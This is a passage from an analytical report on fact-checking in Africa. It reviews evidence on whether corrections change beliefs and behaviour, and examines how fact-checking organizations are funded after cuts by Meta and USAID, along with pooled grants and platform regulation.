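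### How long the effect lasts

Porter and Wood could still detect most of their effects more than two weeks later. In the vaccine study, 39% of the gain remained after about two weeks, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers did not recontact people in Nigeria, Peru or South Africa, so the 39% figure includes no African data.

A study built around the Paris Olympics had more discouraging results for false claims. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed people in South Africa, France and the United States true and false posts, each followed by a fact-check, and surveyed them again about three weeks later. The main analysis covered 606 people, 228 of them South African. On a scale where 6 meant "very inaccurate", they rated false claims they had seen debunked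 3.86 on average and false claims they had never seen 3.79, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Debunking had a lasting effect on only two of the six false claims, one of which was about COVID-19 vaccination.

True statements fared much better. On the same scale, people gave an average of 2.20 to true statements that a fact-check had confirmed and 3.40 to true ones they hadn't seen. "The treatment centre is free and open" may therefore stay with people longer than "it is false that the centre sells organs", although nobody seems to have tested this with Ebola. The main finding of a four-country study, *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, is stated in its title and is consistent with this.

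The South African experiment's final survey took place as the six months of messages ended, so it can't show how quickly the gains faded. Bowles et al. (2022) registered a follow-up to measure those gains about nine months after the messages stopped. The evidence so far favours regular short reminders over a single thorough correction.

### Sharing and behavior

Changing someone's belief may not change what they forward. In the South African experiment, people who received the short texts or the sympathetic podcast reported sharing things from social media less often, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. These are self-reports, and the drop may include true stories. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa*, tested interventions on Facebook Messenger with users in Kenya and Nigeria. Asking people to think about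 accuracy reduced their intention to share false COVID-19 posts by about 5%, while warning flags had no measurable effect. The 5% reduction is in intentions, which are easier to change than habits in a family group.

The largest effect on behavior comes from Zimbabwe. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) describes a two-week experiment with Kubatana during the 2020 COVID-19 lockdown. In the first week, Kubatana sent a message explaining how the virus spread and why distance helped, and in the second, one debunking a fake cure. Each week, a randomly chosen half of its broadcast lists got the message on Monday and the rest got it on Saturday. In a survey sent on Thursday, the share of correct answers was about 7 percentage points higher in the Monday group.

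People might lie about breaking a lockdown, so the researchers didn't ask directly. Some people saw a list of four harmless activities and said how many they had done in the past three days. Others did the same with a fifth item added to the list, visiting friends or family outside the home. Averages of 2.00 and 2.37 (invented figures) would mean that about 37% had made a visit, without anyone having to admit it. By this method, 37% of those still waiting for the message had broken the lockdown, compared with 7% of those who had received it.

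The 30-point fall is probably an overestimate. Only 1–2% of subscribers answered the survey, giving 868 responses, and the reported significance levels imply a margin of error of roughly 27 points either way. The subscribers had also chosen to hear from Kubatana, and the researchers warn against applying the results to the general public. The study is fairly good evidence that a trusted sender can affect behavior early in a crisis, when people are unsure what to do, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

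In the ten-country study, however, corrections had no detectable effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In South Africa, the short texts raised a combined index of reported willingness to be vaccinated and wear masks by 0.16 standard deviations. Staying home this week is a smaller decision than accepting an injection, and six months of messages may persuade people more than a single correction. Ebola teams need families to make both small and large decisions, because they ask them to report symptoms quickly and also to accept isolation and burials by strangers.

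### Warning people before the claim arrives

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a trick before they meet it. It suits small fact-checking teams because a warning can be ready on the first day of an outbreak. Regular fact-checks also seem to work as prebunking, since the South African participants got better at judging stories that no fact-check had covered.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cautions that researchers have done little testing outside North America and Western Europe. A field study on YouTube found that short videos helped people recognize manipulation techniques, but few other field studies exist, and none measured behavior such as sharing. Some warnings may also make people slightly more suspicious of real news, though a recent meta-analysis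 found that they improve judgment overall.

General warnings about AI look weaker still. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), participants read a misleading article written by AI. A warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the warning. In a second experiment, debunking the article's claims reduced that influence. The article was text about economic policy, so the results may not apply to a cloned voice note. Still, posters warning people about deepfakes seem a poor substitute for checking the ones that are circulating.

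Conversations with chatbots have a similar limit, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025). People who use a tip-line chatbot may get the right answer each time without getting better at judging messages themselves.

### Do people reject corrections that hurt their side?

Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the "backfire" effect, in which people cling harder to a false belief when someone corrects it, especially if the truth embarrasses their party. Early studies had found it in some groups, and it is a common objection to fact-checking. Porter and colleagues found no case of it in ten countries, and people of every political leaning moved toward the facts. Wack and colleagues also found none, though they chose claims likely to provoke it, including one about transgender athletes. After seeing fact-checks, however,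 people in their study guessed that about 2 percentage points more of their compatriots believed the false claims. Among the South Africans this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

The objection is partly right. In the vaccine study, the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines changed their minds least. Few of the experiments involved a live contest in which accepting a correction could feel like helping the other side, as in Kenya's timing trap. People who distrust a fact-checking organization can also choose not to subscribe, which no survey experiment allows. Distrust may therefore do more to reduce how many people see a correction than to weaken its effect on those who see it.

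The sender's identity could also matter. *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, a 2026 experiment with about 5,000 young adults in Nairobi and other cities, compares warnings from the European Union with warnings from a local fact-checking organization. One of the test posts imitates advertisements recruiting Kenyans into the Russian army. The results will help donors decide whether to put their own logo on a correction.

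### Why a strong effect can change little

The average effect of a correction on a population is:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

Zimbabwe had at least 5.2 million WhatsApp users by a 2017 estimate, so Kubatana's 27,000 subscribers were about 0.5% of them. If every subscriber had gained the full 7 points, about 1,900 more people would have answered a given question correctly, an average gain of 0.04 percentage points across all users. Even that is probably too high, because the people who answered the survey had probably read the message more carefully than other subscribers.

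Suppose a radio programme reached 30% of the same 5.2 million people but had a much weaker effect, raising the share of listeners who answer correctly by only 2 percentage points (invented figures). About 31,000 more people would answer correctly, more than 16 times the gain from Kubatana's messages. Doubling the effect of those messages would add only another 1,900. An organization with a small audience is likely to do more good by partnering with a radio network than by writing a better fact-check.

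Who hears the correction also matters. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 believe Ebola is a hoax, and a correction reaches 300 residents, including only ten of the believers. It has reached 30% of the town but only 10% of the people who need it. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) notes that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation. One remedy is to work with people who already have large audiences. For SSRC's *General scalable solutions to counter misinformation in the Global South*, researchers planned to recruit 600 journalists and activists with large followings in Kenya, South Africa and Bolivia and to work with a randomly chosen half of them on countering false health claims.

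A fact-check can also do good with very few readers if one of them has the power to act. According to Nieman Reports, Kemi Busari of Dubawa investigated a Nigerian who posed as a doctor and sold hundreds of bottles a month of a herbal "cure" for malaria. Laboratory tests showed that it didn't work and that high doses damaged the kidneys and livers of animals. The authorities arrested him and took the product off the market, which protected customers who never saw the article. This works when a claim has an identifiable author and an official is willing to act, so it can't stop anonymous rumours, such as those about witchcraft.

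## Who pays for fact-checking

Hardly any reader pays for a fact-check. The people protected by Dubawa's malaria investigation paid nothing for it, and in the IFCN survey, 96.4% of organizations said they had no paywall on their fact-checks in 2025. People who believe a false claim are the least likely to buy its correction, so charging would defeat the purpose. Platforms, foundations, foreign governments and parent newsrooms fund the work instead.

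### What each kind of money buys

Meta pays the partners in its fact-checking program to check and rate posts. Dubawa lists these payments as earned income, separate from its grants. Meta has not disclosed the financial terms, according to TechCabal's *Meta’s fact-checking pivot may fuel disinformation and threaten hundreds of jobs*. Neither a price per check nor a monthly quota seems to be public.

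The *Financial Report 2024* of Myth Detector, a Georgian organization, records $132,000 from the program, or exactly $11,000 a month. Payment per check alone would seldom produce such a round figure, so the contract probably had a flat fee or a monthly ceiling that the team always reached. If the ceiling were 30 checks a month (a hypothetical number), the team would earn about $370 per check and nothing for additional checks, however many suspicious posts were waiting.

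TikTok runs a similar program, in which 14.6% of the surveyed organizations took part in 2025.

Foundations and governments mostly give project grants, which pay for the work described in an application. At PesaCheck, the Gates Foundation has paid for fact-checks on health, Google's Jigsaw unit for pan-African research and work on gender, and the International Budget Partnership for activities in Kenya. WhatsApp pays support costs for PesaCheck's tip line. A team can hold several grants and still have no money to pay an editor or to check a claim on a subject no funder chose.

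Some of the money pays for training. German and French development agencies support PesaCheck's courses, and UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, supports PesaCheck's effort to set up fact-checking desks in 270 newsrooms in 20 countries. This money covers trainers, travel and stipends for trainees. It may lead to more fact-checks elsewhere, but it doesn't pay PesaCheck's own staff to write any.

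Donations are the most flexible income, because an organization can usually spend them on rent and salaries. Full Fact in Britain received £426,692 from individual donors in 2025. That was 14% of its £3.05 million income and more than the £342,712 it got from Meta's program. Few readers in Monrovia or Juba could give as much as Full Fact's donors.

Parent organizations fund some fact-checking teams. Africa Uncensored, an investigative newsroom in Nairobi, funds its fact-checking desk from its general budget, according to Piga Firimbi's *How we are funded*. Commercial partnerships supplied 23% of the newsroom's money in 2022 and 31% in 2023, when they were its largest source. 211 Check in South Sudan has turned to its parent organization, Digital Rights Frontlines, as other funding shrinks, Nyariki reports.

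### How the mix changed in 2025

Grants made up 46.2% of average revenue in the IFCN survey, slightly more than in 2024. Meta's share fell from 45.5% to 34.3%, and TikTok's from 11.9% to 5.1%. Of the organizations, 56.9% got at least half of their income from a single source, and only 10.9% got no more than 24% from any one source.

I believe the direction of these changes but not their size. Each organization had to enter shares that added up to 100%, yet the 11 averages published for 2025 add up to about 128%. For 2024, the figures for grants, Meta and TikTok alone add up to 102.7%. The averages probably leave out organizations that entered nothing for a given source. For example, only 12.9% of organizations were TikTok partners in 2024, so if TikTok's 11.9% had been the average for all organizations, those partners would have drawn about 92% of their income from TikTok on average. Part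 of the apparent collapse in 2025 may come from more organizations entering a zero instead of leaving the field blank, which would lower the averages.

Another question in the survey gives a better estimate of Meta's share of revenue. The 85 organizations that answered it placed that share in a band, and 37.7% chose a band above half. The midpoints of the bands imply that Meta supplied about 49% of the average partner's income. Across all the organizations surveyed, including those outside the program, the average is roughly 30%.

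Grants could also have become the largest source of income without growing. Suppose an organization gets $45,000 from grants, $45,000 from Meta and $10,000 from elsewhere. If grants fall to $40,000 and Meta's payments to $30,000, the share from grants rises from 45% to 50%, although the organization has lost a fifth of its income. In 2025, 45.3% of organizations reported lower revenue.

The survey also asked about budgets:

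| Annual budget | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $20,000 | 11.3% | 14.2% |
| $20,001–$100,000 | 29.1% | 22.7% |
| $100,001–$500,000 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| $500,001–$999,999 | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| $1 million or more | 11.3% | 17.0% |

These figures show more organizations at the top, but the share with $100,000 or less fell from about 40% to 37%. Some of the poorest organizations may have grown, closed or lost their accreditation before the 2026 survey. The IFCN, however, interprets the figures as showing fewer organizations in the middle and more at both ends.

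The money is very unevenly spread. If every organization had the midpoint of its budget band, and each of the largest had only $1 million, the 141 organizations would have had about $51 million in total. The 24 largest would have had nearly half of it, and the 52 with $100,000 or less would have had about 4%. Small teams from poorer countries are probably well represented among those 52, though the IFCN doesn't publish their countries.

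When asked to describe their finances, 22.6% of organizations chose "sustainable", meaning they had several sources of funding, commitments lasting years, or reserves. Another 67.2% chose "vulnerable", meaning they were operating but had a weakness such as a single funder or short grants. A further 8.8%, or 12 organizations, said they were in crisis, which could mean trouble paying staff or closure within six months. Together, these last two groups made up 76%. Directors judged their own finances, and the IFCN also gives grants, so those hoping for its help had some reason to sound worried. But their judgments are consistent with the figures on single funders.

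### Inside the accounts

Local Voices Liberia, which opened a fact-checking desk in 2021, is one of the few fact-checkers in low-income countries with available funding figures. A project co-financed by the European Union granted it $159,903 for July 2024 to June 2026, or about $80,000 a year. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) gave another $49,564 through Internews, a nonprofit that supports media in poorer countries.

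At PesaCheck's old cost of about $16,000 per person, $80,000 would pay for five people. But the European grant also has to cover training for journalists and students, radio programs, public forums across the country and a campaign to get fact-checking taught at journalism schools. USAID's money was for fact-checking, training and teaching students to verify information. USAID no longer exists, and the European project was due to end this June. Unless the EU extended it, the desk has had to find a new main funder.

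PesaCheck, Africa's largest fact-checking organization, had many funders in 2018–19, when its team of 11 cost $175,780, but it later came to rely on social media platforms. TechCabal reports that Meta provided 53.4% of its funding in 2022 and 43% in 2023, when TikTok provided another 18%. The fall in Meta's share did not make PesaCheck more independent of platforms, since the two companies together provided 61% of its funding in 2023.

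Dubawa names its funders but doesn't give amounts. Its primary supporter is its parent body, the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development. It describes the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that backs accountability journalism in Nigeria, as a major supporter. Other funders have included the British Council, two German political foundations and the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American grantmaker funded by Congress. Most of Dubawa's earned income comes from Meta's program, but readers can't tell whether losing it would cost Dubawa a tenth of its budget or half.

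Africa Check doesn't seem to have published detailed accounts for 2025 or any record of staff cuts. Its *Our team* page lists current staff but not those who have left. The clearest public sign of trouble is that it told newsletter readers that shrinking funds affect its output.

Georgia and Mongolia are not low-income countries, but their fact-checkers illustrate heavy reliance on Meta. Myth Detector, in Georgia, received $132,000 from Meta in 2024, which was 84.1% of its income. The other $24,965 was a Poynter Institute grant to improve the website's search ranking. That grant alone could not have kept the newsroom open, because salaries cost $56,395.

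Myth Detector may still have had some protection. The major spending it lists comes to about $77,900, half of its income. If it saved the rest, it could have run for another year without Meta's funding. But the accounts don't show whether it did, and taxes, freelancers or other unlisted costs may have left it with almost no reserves.

In Mongolia, Meta was also the main source of revenue for the national fact-checking center founded by the journalist Dulamkhorloo Baatar. USAID was a major supporter of the journalism institute she leads, and funding from both Meta and USAID shrank, according to *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026).

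### One cut after another

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program, affecting contracts with ten US partners, PolitiFact reported. Partners elsewhere kept their contracts but now knew that Meta regarded their work as replaceable. Emmanuel Chenze, chief operating officer of Africa Uncensored, told TechCabal that African fact-checkers could lose a major source of funding, with elections due in Tanzania, Uganda and Kenya.

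The US government then froze foreign aid and dismantled USAID. The sudden end of its program had "a big effect on fact-checkers", Angie Drobnic Holan of the IFCN told a webinar in April 2026. The IFCN says that media spending fell most in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. The National Endowment for Democracy also suspended grants, according to Poynter's *Fact-checkers reached more people in 2025. That didn't help their finances*. At one nonprofit, five reporters left and nobody replaced them, so their colleagues had more work.

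Other governments didn't replace the lost funding. Foreign aid fell by almost a quarter in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record, according to the *International Impact Report 2025* (2026) by ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression. Of the ten largest donors, only Sweden and Italy increased their budgets. Foundations were under pressure too, allAfrica reported in a December 2025 editorial on the year in fact-checking.

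Platforms also stopped funding activities outside their contracts. Google and Meta had sponsored earlier Africa Facts summits, but neither was present at the October 2025 summit in Dakar, and many of the 162 participants paid their own way.

Indicator reported that by January 2026, Meta had renewed many of its contracts outside the United States through the end of the year, often for significantly less money. The latest IFCN survey covers 2025, so the next one will probably be the first to fully reflect these lower rates. Closures have already followed the cuts, and in a 2026 census, Ryan attributes part of the losses to funding pressure.

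It is unclear what will happen to Meta's partners in January 2027. In *Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence*, an interview CIVICUS Lens published on November 5, 2026, Franco Piccato, who directs the Argentine fact-checking organization Chequeado, said that Meta had so far removed professional fact-checking only in the United States. Meta does not seem to have publicly announced contracts for 2027, though partners may have heard privately. An organization in Myth Detector's position would need to know within weeks whether it could pay salaries in the new year.

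Large organizations with many funding sources have suffered too. For several years, Full Fact had relied on big technology companies for more than a third of its income. It told Press Gazette that it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier, although it had kept its team structure.

### When a large funder pays half as much

Suppose the team with eight checkers has a budget of $200,000. Meta pays $120,000, or 60%, and grants cover the rest. Each checker costs $16,000, so the eight cost $128,000. The other $72,000 pays for an editor, rent, software, legal advice and accounting. All these figures are invented except the cost per checker, which comes from PesaCheck's old accounts.

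If Meta halves its payment, the budget falls by 30%, to $140,000. The team still needs an editor and an office, so only $68,000 remains for checkers, enough for four. Output falls by half, from 24 checks a week to 12, or from 20% to 10% of the 120 weekly claims.

That assumes Meta pays a flat fee. The result is much worse if Meta pays by the check and halves the price. Suppose every check qualifies for payment and each checker completes 150 a year. At $100 a check, each checker brings in $15,000 and costs $16,000, so grants must cover the $1,000 gap. The $8,000 in grants left after fixed costs is just enough for eight checkers. At $50 a check, each checker brings in $7,500 and the gap grows to $8,500, so the $8,000 doesn't cover even one.

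A real director would cut the rent, share an editor or look for another grant before losing the team. Many checks also fall outside Meta's program, including those on politicians' claims. But the example shows why the contracts' unpublished terms matter as much as the totals. Myth Detector's round figure of $11,000 a month is consistent with either arrangement.

### What dependence does besides risk

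Counting funders can make an organization look safer than it is. A fact-checker with contracts from Meta, USAID and the National Endowment for Democracy had three funders, but all three were American and all three cut back in 2025. The article *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that Meta ended its American fact-checking program partly to win favor with right-wing politicians. If so, the change of government in Washington contributed to all three cuts. Myth Detector's two funders in 2024 were also American. The IFCN's figure of 56.9% therefore probably understates how many organizations one political change could ruin.

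A Meta contract also helps fact-checks reach people, because it puts labels on posts. Chenze pointed out that without one, fact-checkers would lose the priority Facebook's algorithm had given their content and would have to rely on unpaid reach or buy promotion from Meta. Advertising and research contracts can replace some of the money, but they don't give fact-checkers a way to label false posts.

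Donors can also decide which subjects have staff, as PesaCheck's grants for health and gender show. This can be useful, because health rumors can kill and PesaCheck might have published fewer health checks without the Gates Foundation. But coverage of a subject grows and shrinks with its grants, and a country still needs health checks after a grant ends, as the return of Ebola in DR Congo showed.

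Short contracts limit what an organization can build. A team that wants to follow radio in a local language needs someone who knows the language and the politics, and that person may need a year to learn to do the job well. An editor who can promise work only until December will struggle to recruit them. Two years is long for an election project, but Local Voices Liberia had to start training, broadcasting and university courses in that time.

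Dependence on outside funders also makes fact-checkers easier to accuse of bias. Zuckerberg accused them of political bias when he cut Meta's American program, although Meta had chosen to pay them for years. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can claim that an American company or a foreign government bought it, and can cite a list of funders without showing that any of them changed a verdict. The IFCN code requires independent signatories to publish that list, so greater openness gives critics more to quote.

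Meta's secrecy makes it harder to judge what its fact-checking program achieves. In a January 2026 newsletter, the International Fact-Checking Network said it couldn't fully defend the platforms' programs because they are "not very transparent". Users still saw false posts and concluded that fact-checking had failed, while the labels and reduced distribution on millions of others went largely unnoticed. Meta publishes no African figures on what the work achieved, so a fact-checker in Lagos can't use them to persuade a foundation to replace Meta's money.

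### What fact-checkers say about independence

Full Fact, Dubawa and Local Voices Liberia all state on their funding pages that funders have no say over what they publish. Local Voices Liberia says it agreed this with USAID's agent. PesaCheck goes further, saying that the terms of any grant that comes directly or indirectly from a foreign government guarantee it complete editorial control. According to PesaCheck, its partnerships with UN agencies also exclude donors from editorial decisions.

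Neil Brown, the president of the Poynter Institute, replied to Zuckerberg that fact-checkers reviewed claims independently and showed their sources, while Meta set the program's rules and tools. "Meta always held the cards," he said. This is a strong reply to the charge of censorship but a weaker one to the charge of bias, since a fact-checker could choose claims unfairly without Meta's help. The published work is a better defense against that charge, because readers can check the sources and dispute particular verdicts.

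Contract clauses of this kind protect verdicts reasonably well. A donor that tried to change a "False" to a "Partly False" would break its own agreement, and the fact-checker could make the attempt public. The clauses don't protect the choice of subject, because a donor can influence what gets checked by funding malaria checks and not budget checks. They also don't help when a funder leaves without giving a reason.

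A director may also avoid offending a funder without being asked to. Contracts wouldn't show this, but outsiders could use an organization's archives to count how often it checked claims by or about its funders before and after the money arrived. Meta would be a good subject because false claims about the company and its own claims about safety both circulate widely. Nobody seems to have made this count for African fact-checkers.

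The hardest cases for editorial independence may come from the money that replaces Meta's. Baatar's center in Mongolia kept going partly by working with government bodies and companies, and she called a project with the police against scams "quite a success". She says the center safeguarded its editorial independence. Scams suit such a partnership because the police and the fact-checkers want the same result. Independence would be harder to keep if the police published a false account of a protest and the center had to decide whether to rate it.

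## What could keep fact-checking organizations going

Baatar's project with the police is one of many attempts to replace lost funding. Other fact-checkers have applied to special grant funds, sold training or moved some of their costs onto partners, and African regulators have begun to discuss what platforms owe fact-checkers. Nobody seems to have calculated what African fact-checking costs, so it is unclear whether these efforts will be enough.

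### How much money is needed

The Africa Facts network had 59 member organizations in October 2025. In the survey by the IFCN, the most common annual budget was between $100,001 and $500,000. If every member had a budget in that range, the yearly cost would be:

- lower end: 59 × $100,000 = $5.9 million
- upper end: 59 × $500,000 = $29.5 million

This bound is rough because the budget bands describe accredited organizations worldwide, and at least 41 of the 59 members are not accredited. The upper end is almost certainly too high, since all 141 organizations in the survey, including large teams in rich countries, had about $51 million between them by the earlier estimate. If each of the 59 had a budget of $200,000, like the hypothetical team with eight checkers, the total would be about $12 million. They already receive part of that, so the gap is smaller.

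These sums are modest by the standards of media funding. Full Fact alone had an income of about $4 million in 2025, so the lower end would fund one and a half organizations of its size. South African editors have tried to raise a reported R100 million ($5.5 million) for the first year of a domestic journalism fund, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Africa*. The Media Development Investment Fund reports that it put $9.7 million into independent media in 2025 and manages $119 million across 56 companies. But investors expect their money back, which doesn't suit organizations whose readers don't pay very well.

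On the same assumptions, funding one organization in each of the roughly two dozen low-income countries would cost $2.4 million to $12 million a year. In some of these countries, such as North Korea, independent fact-checking would be impossible even with funding.

### Pooled grants

A grant fund with its own staff can judge applications from places that a foundation in New York or Berlin knows little about, and a newsroom can apply to one fund instead of ten donors. The IFCN runs the main fund of this kind for fact-checkers, the Global Fact Check Fund, which started with a $12 million grant from Google and YouTube, according to Poynter. The money still comes from a platform company, but the IFCN decides who gets it.

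Early grant rounds paid for defined projects. In the ENGAGE round, Poynter (2025) announced up to $100,000 each for 20 projects in 15 countries, partly to develop income beyond the platforms' programs. The later SUSTAIN round pays for running costs, such as keeping staff, and asks for less reporting from grantees. Poynter reports that the IFCN received 51 eligible applications and gave 25 organizations $30,000 each. The IFCN chose another 25 in 2026. One of them, Factchequeado (2026), which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, will use its $30,000 to build a community of individual donors.

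Flexible money helps a small team more than the amount suggests, because it can pay for an editor, which project grants don't cover. But $30,000 covers fewer than two people for a year at PesaCheck's old cost of $16,000 each. It would replace half of the $60,000 the hypothetical team lost when Meta halved its payment, and only for a year.

FactCheckAfrica in Nigeria and Piga Firimbi in Kenya were the only African organizations among the 25 in the first SUSTAIN round. Their 8% share is close to Africa's share of IFCN signatories, but their grants total $60,000, or 1% of the lower estimate for the continent. None of the 25 works in a low-income country. Only signatories can apply, which excludes at least 41 Africa Facts members, probably including many of the teams nearest to closing.

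Grants open to unaccredited teams can be very small. fundsforNGOs' *Technical Support and Small Grant for Fact-Checking Platforms in Nigeria* (2026) advertises grants of up to €4,094.65 each, plus technical help, from an EU-backed project in West Africa. That would pay one person for three or four months. The listing appeared on July 6 with a deadline of July 10, though applicants may have heard of the call earlier.

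The best figures on whether such funds build lasting income come from a larger fund that supports news outlets of all kinds. The International Fund for Public Interest Media's *New Data Shows Resilience of Newsrooms in the Global South* reports that 72% of the outlets it supports had increased their non-grant revenue, by an average of 26%, after about 17 months of funding. The Fund, which had supported 144 outlets by the end of 2025, says its flexible grants have had a stabilizing effect.

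The result is encouraging, but the Fund mentions no comparison group, so it is unclear how the same outlets would have done without its support. It presumably picked promising applicants, some of which would have grown anyway. The 26% also seems to describe only the outlets that grew. If the other 28% had, hypothetically, lost 20% of their non-grant revenue, the average across all of them would be about 13%. Many outlets also start with little non-grant revenue. For an outlet that earns $20,000 a year outside grants, 26% growth adds $5,200, about a third of the cost of one fact-checker.

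The IFCN could run a better test cheaply, since it knows which 26 eligible applicants it turned down in the first SUSTAIN round. It could ask them and the winners about their revenue and output after a year, which would give at least a rough comparison. The winners presumably wrote stronger applications, so the comparison would make the grants look somewhat more effective than they were. Drawing lots among the applicants near the cut-off in a later round would remove most of that bias.

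Pooled funds can also lose their donors. By February 2025, USAID had paid the International Fund $19.2 million of the $20 million it had committed, according to federal spending records cited by InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning groups. USAID can't renew the grant. Pooling still gives each outlet some time to adjust when a donor leaves.

### Legal duties on platforms

Governments can regulate platforms as well as ask them for money. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and to undergo independent audits. The European Commission has indicated that Meta should assess the risks of dropping fact-checkers in the EU before doing so, and publish the results, according to the Polish outlet XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*. Under a related code on disinformation, companies make voluntary commitments and report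 on them regularly, which is why Meta publishes counts of labeled posts for EU countries.

The act makes it awkward for Meta to drop fact-checkers, though it doesn't require Meta to pay them. Meta would have to argue in public that user-written notes reduce the risks as well as labels do, and the EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Mikołaj Rogalewicz, a disinformation expert whom XYZ interviewed, thinks this regulation is a key reason why Meta still works with fact-checkers. He may be right, but Meta also renewed many contracts in countries without such a law. The clearest evidence for his view would be Meta ending those contracts while keeping the European ones.

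Even in Europe, the law doesn't determine how much fact-checking Meta buys. Demagog, a Polish partner, told XYZ that Meta labeled more than 68 million items in the EU in the second half of 2023. Meta reported just over 17 million for the same months of 2025. It may have changed how it counts, but there is no sign in these figures that regulation has kept the program at its old size. Demagog wouldn't discuss its contract, which has a confidentiality clause.

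### An African version

The nearest African equivalent comes from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body. In March 2025 it declared that community notes are no substitute for independent fact-checking. Its *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies* (2025) calls on companies to assess the effects on human rights before they change their services, especially around elections, epidemics and possible conflict. The resolution also calls for African access to platform data equal to the best available elsewhere, but it does not require companies to pay anyone.

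*Why Africa Is Sounding the Alarm on Platforms' Shift in Content Moderation* (Ayalew, 2025) calls the resolution a landmark, but its practical effect depends on guidelines for governments, which the African Commission asked its special rapporteur on freedom of expression to develop. She was still inviting contributions in May, according to her *Intersession Report* (Topsy-Sonoo, 2026). When African regulators discussed the guidelines in Pretoria in February, participants stressed that they needed the technology companies' cooperation, Moxii Africa reports. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine companies that refuse to cooperate.

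African governments could copy the least expensive part of the European system. They could require Meta to publish how many posts it labels in each country and to assess the risks before it ends a program. No ministry would have to judge what is true, and fact-checkers would get the African figures they now lack. Small countries would have little leverage on their own, so the rule would work better if many adopted it together.

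A stronger law could do harm if a government abused it. Topsy-Sonoo's report lists the letters that the Commission sent to governments over six months. One was about Gabon, which had blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, reportedly to stop false information. Two were about people in Egypt charged with spreading false news. In Mali, a low-income country, a court of appeal upheld a two-year prison sentence for Moussa Mara over a post on X. A government that used its power this way could also choose which fact-checkers platforms must pay, leaving out its critics.

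The Gambia, also low-income, opened a state center to respond to misinformation in April 2026. The Commission welcomed it two days later, adding that measures against disinformation must not violate free expression. The center may be useful, for example by quickly answering questions about health services, but it couldn't judge the government independently. A law on platform payments would be safer if an independent body accredited the recipients and the money never passed through a ministry.

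### What South Africa got

South Africa has gone furthest in making platforms support the media. Its Competition Commission spent more than two years investigating how platforms affect news organizations. Its provisional report proposed that social media platforms partner with the media on fact-checking and pay for it, according to Engineering News' *Provisional inquiry report outlines measures to reshape South Africa's digital platforms market*. The Commission also suggested a levy of 5–10% on search, social media and AI companies if they reached no agreement.

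Neither proposal seems to have survived into the final report of November 2025. In *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, Markovitz, who directs a think tank that took part in the inquiry, lists many remedies but no payment for fact-checking, and he notes that the levy was dropped. He attributes the levy's removal to American threats of retaliation against countries that tax digital companies, and to the demands of South Africa's own treasury and legislature.

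The Commission won a package of R688 million ($40 million) over five years from Google. More than half goes to a Google program for national publishers and broadcasters, and the rest includes an AI innovation fund and money for small and community media. Part of the community money was an earlier commitment. At $8 million a year, the package is larger than the lower estimate for all Africa Facts members combined, and it supports the media of one upper-middle-income country.

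Fact-checkers may benefit indirectly. News24, the country's largest news site, has a full-time disinformation desk, which money for the publisher could help keep open. A stand-alone charity would have to qualify as a news publisher, and several of the biggest benefits are open only to members of the Press Council or its broadcasting counterpart. This requirement is worth copying because an independent body decides who counts as a publisher. But the Commission directed no platform money to the Press Council itself, which could leave the council short of funds.

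Meta gave much less than Google. Its offer included advertising credits, which the Daily Maverick compared to "a digital pat on the back". Organizations can use these credits to promote fact-checks on Facebook but not to pay the people who write them.

*A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* (Markovitz, 2025) presents the settlement as close to the limit of what a regulator in the Global South can achieve. Platforms must swear each year that they have complied, and a tribunal can penalize those that persistently don't. Fighting for more might have meant years in court while newsrooms got nothing. Liberia or Malawi, with smaller advertising markets, would have less bargaining power than South Africa.

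Voluntary agreements are easier to get. In October 2026, South Africa's electoral commission signed one with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Moxii Africa to counter disinformation before local elections, according to Moxii Africa's *South Africa*. They signed it only weeks before the vote, which left little time to set up a new checking service.

### Selling training, research and archives

PolitiFact, the American fact-checker that lost its Meta contract in 2025, is the most hopeful example of earned income. It ended the year with nearly $3 million in revenue, enough to cover the deficit that Meta left, according to INMA's *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker*. Its new work includes training other newsrooms to check their own stories. However, this is PolitiFact's own account, and its customers are in one of the world's richest media markets. Ryan reports that Logically Facts, in Ireland,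 also earned its income, from Meta and TikTok, and stopped publishing in 2025 when it lost both.

In South Sudan, 211 Check works with international aid groups to train journalists and community groups, according to Nyariki. Selling such courses is a sensible business, but aid budgets would ultimately pay for them, so this income would probably fall along with grants. Newsrooms in Juba can hardly afford to replace the aid groups as customers.

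Courses also take up staff time. Suppose an aid group pays $2,000 for a course, of which travel and a venue take $800. Preparing and teaching it takes eight working days, or about $560 of a $16,000 annual salary. The team clears about $640 per course and needs 25 courses to pay for one extra fact-checker. Those courses take 200 working days, nearly a full year for one person. All the figures in this example except the salary are invented, but they illustrate why a team can be busy with training and still publish few more checks. On average, organizations in the IFCN survey got roughly 6% of their revenue from training and 2% from research or consulting.

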